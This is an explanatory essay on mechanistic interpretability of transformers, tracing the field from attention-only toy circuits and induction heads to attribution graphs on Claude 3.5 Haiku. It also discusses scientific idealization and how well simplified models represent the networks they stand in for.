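# From attention-only transformer circuits to attribution graphs on frontier models

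## What a transformer computes, and what an idealized model is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by working out the computation inside it, much as an engineer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The explanation is usually given in terms of circuits, small sets of parts that interact to produce some behaviour. Work on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, began in earnest with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They analysed toy networks of at most two layers, built without MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters. By March 2025, another Anthropic team was drawing attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps behind a single answer, for a commercial model,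 Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

None of the methods from the toy circuits to the attribution graphs describes all of a working language model. The 2025 graphs do cover the MLP layers, but through a trained substitute, and they take the model's attention patterns as given. To judge what each step gained and what it still simplifies, we need to know what a transformer computes and what it means for one thing to be a simplified model of another.

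### One prompt, from tokens to logits

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses this as its introductory example. The answer seems to need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but the model produces it in a single pass, without writing anything in between.

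A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters from a fixed vocabulary. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. The embedding matrix, W_E, has one column for each entry. Looking up each token's column gives a vector x at each position of the prompt, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. At this stage, the vector at "Dallas" encodes little besides the token's identity.

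Each layer then reads x, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it does no processing of its own. Layers pass information to each other only through it, and what an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some layer cancels it by adding its negative.

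The individual numbers in x have no special meaning. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore learn little from looking at a single entry of x, such as the 300th, and have to look for directions in the space instead.

The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, stacks 96 of them.

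An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several heads that work in parallel. For each position i, a head computes positive weights over that position and the ones before it, which sum to one. The weight A_ij sets how much position i draws from position j, and together the weights form a matrix A, the attention pattern. The head multiplies the vector at each position j by a fixed matrix and by A_ij, sums the results, and adds the total to the stream at position i. In the Dallas prompt, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last token, "is", which initially contains no information about Dallas. A head, or a chain of heads, has to move that information, or something earlier layers computed from it, to the last position.

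The weights in A also depend on x. A head scores each pair of positions by multiplying their vectors together with another fixed matrix between them, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The QK circuit is the part of a head that determines where it attends, and the OV circuit is the part that determines what it carries over.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies x by a matrix to get the inputs to its neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each input, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to the size of x. There are typically four times as many neurons as entries in x. The nonlinear function lets large positive inputs through and pushes negative ones towards zero, so a neuron can be active for one combination of inputs and output almost nothing for the rest. An MLP layer could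 plausibly get from "Dallas" to "Texas", since that requires looking up a fact rather than moving information between positions.

Before each of these reads, a normalization step subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything here except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can merge into the neighbouring weights. The division can't be merged this way because the divisor changes with every vector.

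After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the final x into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "Austin" has the highest. This prediction uses only the vector at the last position, so earlier tokens affect it only through the information that attention heads moved to that position.

Nearly all of this is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, which one can expand into separate terms and read one at a time. Three operations between the embedding and the logits can't be expanded this way: the softmax that produces A, the nonlinear function in the MLP neurons, and the division in the normalization step. Much of the history since 2021 is about how researchers handled these three. Elhage and colleagues dropped the MLP layers, set normalization aside, and analysed what the heads carry separately from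 what determines where they attend. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP neurons with a substitute that is easier to trace, and fixed A and the normalization divisors at the values the model had produced on the prompt being studied.

### Features, circuits and why researchers intervene

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given text) that responds to a recognisable property of that text. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, another to places where the name of a capital city should come next. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells in biology, and admit that the notion is still fuzzy and shifts as the tools improve. The parts of a circuit can be features, as in the attribution graphs, or larger components such as whole attention heads, as in the toy models. The toy models used heads partly out of necessity. Chris Olah,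 who led the 2021 project, recalls in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that the team then had no way to extract features that a network stores on top of one another, so it described heads through the eigenvalues of their matrices.

To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually collect the passages on which it responds most strongly and look for what they have in common. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the feature affects the model's output. For example, a feature that responds to Texas-related text may be active on the Dallas prompt, but the model might have memorized the completion from a similar sentence in its training data. The Texas feature would then be a by-product with no part in producing "Austin".

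Interventions address that gap. In an ablation, the researcher removes a part, for instance by setting its output to zero, and observes what changes downstream. In steering, the researcher turns a feature up or down, sometimes far past its normal range, and observes how the output changes. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues set groups of features to a negative multiple of their original activity. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model answer with other state capitals. Then they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the state features had no effect on the answer, although the same analysis also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside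 the two-step route.

A more recent example shows that correlation can be a poor guide to what a feature does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both responded to the word "green", in similar contexts and at similar depths. The usual descriptions would barely distinguish them. Inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature contributed to writing hexadecimal colour codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

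They then assembled ten groups of three to five such lookalikes, with one effective feature in each, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing would average 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activate each feature most. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. Ten groups is a small sample, and Goel and colleagues picked them for being confusable, so the scores don't measure how often a typical feature misleads. But knowing when a feature activates can be little better than guessing for predicting what it does.

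Interventions can also mislead. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to alter roughly 3 to 10 per cent of a model's attention heads before one of its predictions changed. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head compensates. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part had no role. Very strong steering can push a network into states that no real text would produce, so its effects may reflect the intervention more than the network's normal computation.

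### Idealization

In this field, "model" can mean a language model, which is the thing under study, or a scientific model, which is a stand-in that people use to study something else. Philosophers call that something else the model's target. The toy transformers of 2021 and the substitute networks of 2025 are language models that also serve as idealized stand-ins.

An idealization, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains the term, is a deliberate simplification or distortion that makes something complicated easier to handle or understand. A falling body will do as an example. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, a seminar handout, works through a version that comes from the philosopher John Norton. Gravity accelerates a body of unit mass at a rate g, and the surrounding medium slows it in proportion to its speed v, with a small coefficient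 μ:

dv/dt = g − μv

If the body starts from rest, its speed after time t is

v = (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)) = gt − gμt²/2 + …

Setting μ to zero leaves v = gt, the law for a fall in a vacuum. Using this law for a body falling in air is a distortion, because it assumes there is no air resistance. Leaving out the body's colour is only an omission, since it makes nothing in the equation false. Many philosophers call omissions "abstraction" and distortions "idealization". The boundary is contested, though, because some writers hold that neglecting a factor that makes a causal difference is already a falsehood.

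In interpretability research, whether a simplification omits or distorts can depend on the question a researcher asks. An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns does not explain why the heads attended where they did, but it uses the model's true patterns for that prompt, so it only omits something. If a researcher then suppresses the "Texas" features, the real model recomputes its later attention patterns, while the simplified version keeps the old ones. If the two sets of patterns differ, the simplified version misrepresents the model.

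The attention-only transformers are real networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, and a correct analysis of one does not distort that network. Distortion arises when we use the toy network to represent GPT-3. In Norton's terms, an approximation describes the target itself inexactly, while an idealization uses a second system, real or imagined, to represent the target.

De-idealization means removing such a simplification to bring the model closer to its target. For the falling body, this means restoring the drag term −μv, which also shows how accurate the vacuum law was. The leading correction is a fraction μt/2 of the speed that law predicts. It is negligible early in the fall but large later, when the real body approaches a constant speed and the idealized one keeps accelerating.

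*De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) argues that comparing a model with a less idealized one is enough to show where the cruder model is reliable. Luo and Chua reject the stricter requirement that de-idealization end in a complete representation of the target, because physicists never have one. They draw on Ernan McMullin, who in his 1985 account of "Galilean idealization" described only adding complexities back gradually. They count Arnold Sommerfeld's addition of relativity to Niels Bohr's model of the atom as de-idealization. The new version predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, although it still treated the proton as having no internal structure.

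Language models are an unusual case in this debate because the complete representation exists. Anyone with the weights and the code can compute every activation on any prompt. Researchers can therefore compare a simplified version with the original number by number, which Bohr could not do. But restoring every detail would only reproduce the model they set out to explain, so any explanation a person could read has to keep some simplification.

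Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) classifies idealizations by what scientists intend with them. In Galilean idealization, they introduce distortions to make a problem tractable and intend to correct them later. In minimalist idealization, they include only the core causes of a phenomenon, and would leave the rest out even if they could handle them. In multiple-models idealization, they keep several incompatible models, each useful for something, with no plan to merge them. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg's *Idealization* (2014) adds that each kind has its own justification. The same inaccuracy can therefore be a serious fault under one kind and harmless under another. For example, a Galilean idealizer who leaves out the MLP layers must explain how they will be added back, while a minimalist need only show that they make no difference to the behaviour in question.

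## Attention-only transformers as a sum of paths

Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers to simplify the model. They call the omission "a major weakness of our work" and say they plan to correct it. One reason was that attention heads posed new problems, since earlier circuits research had studied image-recognition networks, which have nothing like them, and these problems were easier to work on in isolation. The team had also made much less progress on MLP neurons than on attention heads.

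### What the toy models leave out

A typical layer in the toy models has 12 heads that each work with 64 numbers per token, and the residual stream has 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues describe removing the MLP layers as a substantive change, but they regard leaving out biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) and layer normalization as superficial. The trained networks did have layer normalization, but the analysis ignored it.

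A model without biases can reproduce any model that has them if one entry of the residual stream always equals one, because a weight on that entry then acts as a bias.

Normalization is harder to ignore because it involves division. In a one-layer model, the stream holds only the token's embedding when the attention layer reads it, so one can normalize every embedding in advance and then ignore this step. The last normalization, before the unembedding, divides all the contributions at a position by the same number, so their proportions stay the same. In deeper models, contributions that pass through different layers are divided by different numbers, and Elhage and colleagues concede that this makes them hard to compare.

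Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how much this omission matters in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They removed the division from OpenAI's GPT-2 models by replacing each divisor with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. The loss (average prediction error) of the largest version, GPT-2 XL, rose by only about 0.03, so a language model of this kind hardly needs the division.

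But ignoring the division in a model that still has it can mislead. Baroni and colleagues measured the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the logits. They compared this with the usual shortcut, which keeps the divisor at its recorded value. The two differed by about 49 per cent of the average effect size, because removing a head also changes the divisor. In the model without normalization the difference was zero, as expected mathematically. So the shortcut correctly splits the logits of an actual run into contributions, but it poorly predicts the effect of removing a part.

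### From a bigram table to a sum of paths

With no layers at all, the model embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Let t be the token written as a one-hot vector, with a one in that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The logits are then

W_U W_E t

The model has no way to move information between positions, so it has to predict the next token from the current one alone. The best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, or how often each token follows each other token. W_U W_E is in effect a table with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns. If the stream has 768 dimensions, the two matrices hold about 77 million numbers, far fewer than the table's 2.5 billion entries, so the table is a compressed approximation of the bigram statistics. The unembedding should not simply undo the embedding, because the model would then predict that every token repeats itself.

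The same product appears in the equations of every larger transformer, because a token's embedding always has a direct path through the residual stream to the output. In larger models, the product no longer holds the full bigram table, since other parts of the model predict some of the bigram statistics. Elhage and colleagues find that it often covers bigrams that general grammatical rules miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

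In full-sized models with MLP layers, most of the bigram knowledge seems to be stored outside W_U W_E, so reading that product as the model's bigram table would miss much of it. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models for the smallest set of weights that could still make bigram predictions when all the others were set to zero, leaving the embeddings and normalization unchanged. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 per cent of the non-embedding weights were enough to make predictions that had a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram probabilities. The largest share of these weights was in the first MLP layer.

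To add an attention layer, we need a formula for what a head adds to the stream. The fixed matrix that a head applies to each position's vector comes in two parts. W_V reduces the stream vector x_j to 64 numbers before the head takes its weighted sum, and W_O returns the sum to 768 dimensions. A weighted sum over positions and a matrix multiplication at each position can happen in either order, so the two matrices combine into one, W_OV = W_O W_V. The head's output at position i is

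Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

Standard descriptions of the transformer join the outputs of all the heads end to end and multiply them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as each head adding its output to the residual stream separately.

The stream after the attention layer is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads. Multiplying by W_U and expanding the brackets gives the logits at position i:

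W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W^h_OV W_E) t_j

The first term is the direct path. Each head adds a term for the path from an earlier token, through that head, to the output. In the original paper's notation, this term is A ⊗ W_U W_OV W_E, where A mixes positions and W_U W_OV W_E acts on each position's vector separately. A layer with 12 heads therefore gives 13 terms. This method, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path through the model.

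The matrix products in the expansion are examples of virtual weights. If an early layer writes to the stream with a matrix W_O and a later layer reads from it with W_I, the product W_I W_O describes how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, even though the model doesn't store this product. Elhage and colleagues prefer to study these products because the stream is crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding MLP layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons communicate through it.

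Each head's term involves two tables, both with one row and one column per vocabulary entry:

- The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the change in every possible next token's logit when the head attends fully to a given token.
- The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the score for attending from one token to another. Here W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K combines the two matrices that compute a head's queries and keys, the vectors it compares to decide where to attend.

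These formulas leave out word order. The toy models add position information only to the inputs of W_Q and W_K, so it affects where a head attends but never enters the residual stream. A few heads in the one-layer models depend mainly on position, including one that attends to either the current token or the one before it. Many other transformers add position information to the residual stream, so it enters every term. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses the same expansion for one-head models of this kind and splits each circuit into a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on position.

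### Freezing the attention patterns

The expansion is linear only when the attention patterns A are held fixed, because A depends on the tokens. Elhage and colleagues justify treating A separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice on the same prompt. We record every head's attention pattern in the first run, then use those patterns in the second run in place of the ones the heads would compute.

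In the second run, every A_ij is a constant, so each token t_j affects the logits only through multiplication by fixed matrices. This makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, so we can compute each token's contribution separately, and the contributions add up to the logits. The second run gives exactly the same logits as the first because the inserted numbers are the ones the model would have computed.

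This holds only for the recorded prompt, because the real model would recompute its patterns if a token changed.

In 2021 the method lost nothing, because the patterns had an explicit formula of their own. In a one-layer model, a head's pattern is

A = softmax(tᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E t)

where t now stands for all the prompt's tokens together, and the head ignores later positions. Elhage and colleagues studied this half of the head as well. Anyone who has both circuits can compute the patterns from the first and the logits from the second, and so recover the whole model (up to the treatment of normalization). The first attribution graphs of 2025 kept only the recorded patterns, a gap that Kamath and colleagues later tried to fill.

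It is easy to make a frozen model match the original exactly on one prompt. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) also freezes the normalization steps and the nonlinear functions in the MLP layers, which makes an entire modern language model linear for a given input. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the resulting linear maps reproduced the outputs of a range of models with a relative error of about one in a million. Any transformer can be frozen this way, so we learn little from a perfect match alone. The one-layer case was informative because the frozen quantities had a formula simple enough to study.

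### Skip-trigrams and their bugs

The two circuits of a head together link three tokens. The head attends from the current token back to an earlier source token, and the source token changes the logit of a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram, because any amount of text can separate the first token from the other two. In "keep … in mind", the source token is "keep", the current token is "in" and the next token is "mind".

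A head can't store each skip-trigram separately. The current token affects only how much the head attends to the source token, and the source token alone determines which next tokens become more likely. The strength of a skip-trigram such as "keep … in mind" is therefore a product of two numbers, one for the pair "keep" and "in" and one for the pair "keep" and "mind".

Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose a head should help with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at". In its OV circuit, full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay". Multiplying gives the actual changes:

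| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Change for "mind" | Change for "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| at | 0.4 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

The head makes both intended phrases more likely, but also "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". An increase of 1.5 multiplies the odds of "bay" after "in" by about 4.5. After "at", the head raises "mind" more than "bay". Different numbers would change the size of these errors, but any single head that makes both correct phrases more likely must also make both wrong ones more likely.

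Other parts of the model can partly compensate. The direct path could make "mind" less likely after "at", but it would do so after every "at", whether or not "keep" had appeared. A second head could take over one of the phrases, but that would displace whatever else the head might have done. Elhage and colleagues think tolerating the error is probably a good trade for the model, and report that such bugs are very common in their one-layer models. They did not measure how much the bugs reduce prediction accuracy, and left open whether larger models have them too.

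Most of the strong skip-trigrams reported in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" involve copying. A head attends to a token that could plausibly come next and raises the probability of that same token. Some cases depend on how the tokenizer splits words. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph". Other skip-trigrams encode factual knowledge. For example, "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the probability of "nes", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament.

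### A test for copying

Picking out striking entries by hand doesn't show how common copying is, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a number that would summarize a whole OV circuit. They used its eigenvalues. If M is the OV circuit, an eigenvector v is a weighted combination of tokens for which

M v = λ v

where the number λ is the eigenvalue. When λ is positive, attending to that combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. It might, for instance, contrast plural words with singular ones, in which case plural words would promote plural words and singular words would promote singular ones. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large surplus of positive ones suggests copying.

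The summary statistic is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, Σλ / Σ|λ|. It equals 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and is near 0 for a random matrix. The calculation takes little compute even though the table is large. All the information passes through the head's 64 numbers, so a 64 × 64 matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying significantly, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables.

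A high score does not prove that every token promotes itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV circuit

M = [ −1  3 ; −2  4 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it gets the top score. But each column lists the effects of attending to one token, and the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The second token raises its own logit by 4, which more than makes up for it. This can happen when the eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the tokens' effects on themselves, so a surplus of positive eigenvalues shows copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and say they have no fully satisfactory definition of a copying head. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that carried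 over a mixture of gender, number and tense rather than particular words.

Two later papers compared interpretations of heads' weights with the heads' behaviour on text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that, in small attention-only models, the eigenvalue measure correlates well with a copying score measured from the heads' behaviour when the model runs. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses the diagonal of the OV circuit, instead of its eigenvalues, to study a head in GPT-2 Small that appears to do the opposite of copying. If the head suppresses whatever token it attends to, each diagonal entry should be the most negative in its column. When the head attended strongly to a token in ordinary web text, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78 per cent of cases.

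To get a usable table for a model with MLP layers, though, *Copy Suppression* had to pass the embeddings through the first MLP layer before applying the head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) lists this as one of several variants of the method that researchers have since used. The extra step fits with Chang and Bergen's finding that the first MLP layer already turns the stream sharply away from the current token and towards predictions of the next.

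In *Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with the Language of Features*, an informal note that Anthropic published in July 2025, Chris Olah explains why the eigenvalue test worked. For any feature X that detects some property of the text, he assumes a matching feature say(X) that makes the model produce text with that property. A copying head turns X into say(X). In a table with the features a head reads along one side and the say-features it writes along the other, a copying head would have large positive entries down the diagonal, and its eigenvalues would be positive.

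The 2021 paper used token embeddings in place of X and unembedding directions in place of say(X). Olah argues that this was reasonable for small models, where the earliest features are close to single tokens and the latest ones close to single predictions. His account also suggests that the test should become less reliable with depth, because a head in the middle of a large model mostly reads and writes features that don't correspond to individual tokens. A table of tokens would show little of what such a head copies. The note reinterprets the earlier results without new experiments.

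### Whether one-layer models are "fully understood"

Elhage and colleagues say that whether they now fully understand one-layer attention-only models depends on what "fully understand" means. Every entry in the expanded tables has a plain meaning in terms of tokens, and in their view no algorithmic mystery remains. They compare this to understanding a giant linear regression, or a large database that one knows how to query.

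The expansion makes each number meaningful, but the tables are far too large for anyone to read. One expanded OV matrix has 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion entries. With 12 heads, two circuits per head and the direct path, the total exceeds 60 billion, nearly 800 times the model's roughly 80 million parameters.

Single entries can also be hard to interpret. The softmax compares scores only among the tokens that one position can attend to, so adding 10 to every score in a row of the QK circuit wouldn't change the attention pattern. Scores in different rows therefore can't be compared. A head may also show no effect for some pair of tokens only because another head already provides it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example of such sharing in a trained model, where most heads in one layer contributed at least weakly to attending to the previous token, and even the strongest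 gave that token only about 60 per cent of its attention.

A more basic objection is that a one-layer model can do things that no list of skip-trigrams can describe. A head's attention weights sum to one, so more attention to one token means less to the others. Suppose that in the example above, "keep" got its weight of 0.5 because it and a token at the start of the prompt had equal scores, and all other tokens scored too low to matter. If we add a third token whose score is 2.1 higher, the exponentials in the softmax give it about eight times the weight of either of the others. The attention to "keep" falls to about 0.1, and the head adds 0.4 to the logit of "mind" instead of 2.0. This can happen even if the third token has no effect of its own in the OV circuit. A head could use this to switch off a group of skip-trigrams in, say, program code, and looking up the skip-trigrams one at a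 time would not reveal it.

Elhage and colleagues mention in passing that the attention weight depends on all the tokens the head can attend to, but they make little use of this when they describe the model as a collection of skip-trigrams. The two circuits still determine the model's behaviour exactly, provided one applies the softmax to the actual prompt. But it is a mistake to read a fixed strength for each skip-trigram off the model's weights, because that strength also depends on the surrounding text.

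Small trained models show another limit of the token tables. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models on sequences in which two names appear and then one repeats. After "John Mary Mary", the correct answer is "John". The model with one head divided its probability about equally between the two names, while the model with two heads got all 60 possible sequences right.

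No sum of skip-trigrams that ignores word order can do this. Suppose each occurrence of a name adds s to that name's logit and o to every other name's. After "John Mary Mary", John's total is s + 2o, Mary's is 2s + o, and an absent name's is 3o. John's total exceeds Mary's only if o > s, but it exceeds the absent name's only if s > o. Using different numbers for different names doesn't help, because averaging over all the ways of swapping the names gives the same contradiction.

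A table that also recorded positions could avoid this problem by adding to the logits of the first two names and subtracting from the logit of the third. Adhikari's model does use position, since its accuracy fell to about 70 per cent when he trained it without position information. So this result is evidence against tables of tokens alone, but weaker evidence about competition for attention.

How much these limits matter for ordinary text is an empirical question. One-layer models do seem to capture something that deeper models learn partway through training. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes two-layer attention-only models that behave like a zero-layer model early in training, and then like a one-layer model. They later diverge from the one-layer model as heads in the second layer begin to use the output of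 heads in the first layer.

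## Induction heads and the step from toy models to large ones

A one-layer attention-only model works mainly from tables of tokens. In a two-layer model, the second layer can also use the first layer's output. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer models did this to continue repeated text, whatever tokens it contained, through attention heads they named "induction heads".

### Three kinds of composition

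An attention head reads the residual stream to compute a query at the current position, a key at each position it could attend to, and a value, which is the information it moves to the current position. An earlier head can influence any of the three by writing to the part of the stream that the later head reads. These influences are called Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes the information it moves.

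To see where these come from, take a single first-layer head with attention pattern A and matrix W_OV. After it has run, the stream at position i is

r_i = x_i + Σ_k A_ik W_OV x_k

where x_i is the token's embedding. A second-layer head with its own matrix W_QK scores the pair of positions i and j as r_iᵀ W_QK r_j. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

- x_iᵀ W_QK x_j compares the two tokens themselves, as in a one-layer model.
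- Σ_k A_jk x_iᵀ W_QK W_OV x_k compares the current token with what the first head moved to position j. This is K-composition.
- Σ_k A_ik x_kᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK x_j compares what the first head moved to the current position with the token at j. This is Q-composition.
- The remaining term compares what the first head moved to i with what it moved to j, and so involves both.

V-composition appears in the logits rather than the attention scores. If the second head has pattern A′ and matrix W′_OV, the pair moves information like a single head with pattern A′A and matrix W′_OV W_OV. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the pair moves information from two tokens back. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so virtual heads could matter more in deep models than in shallow ones.

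### How an induction head completes "Dursley"

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* repeats the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the name has appeared once and the text now reads "Mrs Durs". The model gets to "ley" in three steps:

1. At the earlier "ley", a first-layer head attends one token back and writes information about "urs" into the stream. This is a previous-token head.
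2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer computes a query from "urs". Its key at the earlier "ley" now reflects "urs" as well, so the two match and the head attends to "ley".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies what it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

The second step uses the K-composition term, whose score is high when the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E matches each token with itself. The same weights therefore work for "Dursley", "Potter" or a nonsense string, whereas a skip-trigram such as "keep … in mind" needs weights for those particular words. When the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

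An ordinary model needs two attention layers for this because the stream at "ley" initially contains nothing about the token before it. It doesn't need MLP layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, that learned to match items with labels given earlier in the prompt. The researchers removed the MLP layers because they were neither necessary nor useful for the task. Leaving them out is therefore a justified minimalist idealization for this behaviour, at least in a synthetic setting.

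### Evidence in the two-layer model

A head might predict "ley" only because the model learned the name in training. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing the statistics of English does not help predict these tokens, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also checks the weights. If the three steps are right, the matching matrix and the OV circuit should both have mostly positive eigenvalues. In a plot of every head by these two measures, all the induction heads lie in the extreme corner where both are positive. The paper argues that this result isn't circular, even though the heads were first picked out for their strong K-composition, because strong K-composition doesn't make the matching matrix's eigenvalues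 positive and implies nothing about the OV circuit.

Another test asked whether virtual attention heads mattered in total, even if each one was weak. It relies on frozen attention patterns:

- The first run records every head's pattern.
- The second run uses the recorded patterns but keeps all head outputs out of the stream, so only the direct path reaches the logits. The researchers save what each head would have written from the embeddings alone.
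- The third run adds those saved outputs. It includes the direct path and each single head, but no virtual heads.

The differences in loss between successive runs, ending with the full model, show how much the terms of each order contribute. Virtual heads contributed little in this model, and the results suggested studying the individual heads of the second layer.

This test can't detect Q- or K-composition, because the recorded patterns already contain their effects. If the previous-token head's output were deleted from the third run, the induction head would still attend to "ley", so the previous-token head looks much less useful than it is. The attribution graphs of 2025 have the same limitation.

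One diagram in the original paper was wrong. To measure K-composition between two heads, Elhage and colleagues computed

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

and subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The diagram showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. Olah later reported a bug in the software, which had rearranged the factors of each product to save computation. That is allowed for traces and non-zero eigenvalues, but it can change the norm. For example, if A = [0 1 ; 0 0] and B = [1 0 ; 0 0], then AB has norm 0 and BA has norm 1.

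The faulty measure happened to respond strongly to the link between induction heads and previous-token heads, and it filtered out other links. In the corrected diagram, that link is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model is therefore less simple than it had seemed, but the bug affected no other diagram, so the other evidence stands.

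### How much the three-step account leaves out

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research measured how much of an induction head's behaviour the three steps explain in *Causal Scrubbing*. Any explanation of a circuit implies that some activations don't matter, so the researchers replaced those activations with ones from an unrelated text and checked whether the model performed as well as before.

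*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied the method to another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer and two induction heads. The evaluation covered only predictions after tokens where induction tends to help. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table gives the percentage of this increase that disappeared when the heads received the correct text only through the paths that each hypothesis counts as important.

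| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also uses the actual patterns of the previous-token head and of heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |

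The simple account was least accurate for queries. It assumes that the query comes only from the current token's embedding, but the induction heads also depend on the output of several first-layer heads. These first-layer heads attend largely to the current token, or to earlier copies of it, and add a transformed version of that token to the residual stream. The induction heads also seem to match more than one token, which would help with "Dursley", where both "D" and "urs" recur. This fits the corrected composition diagram.

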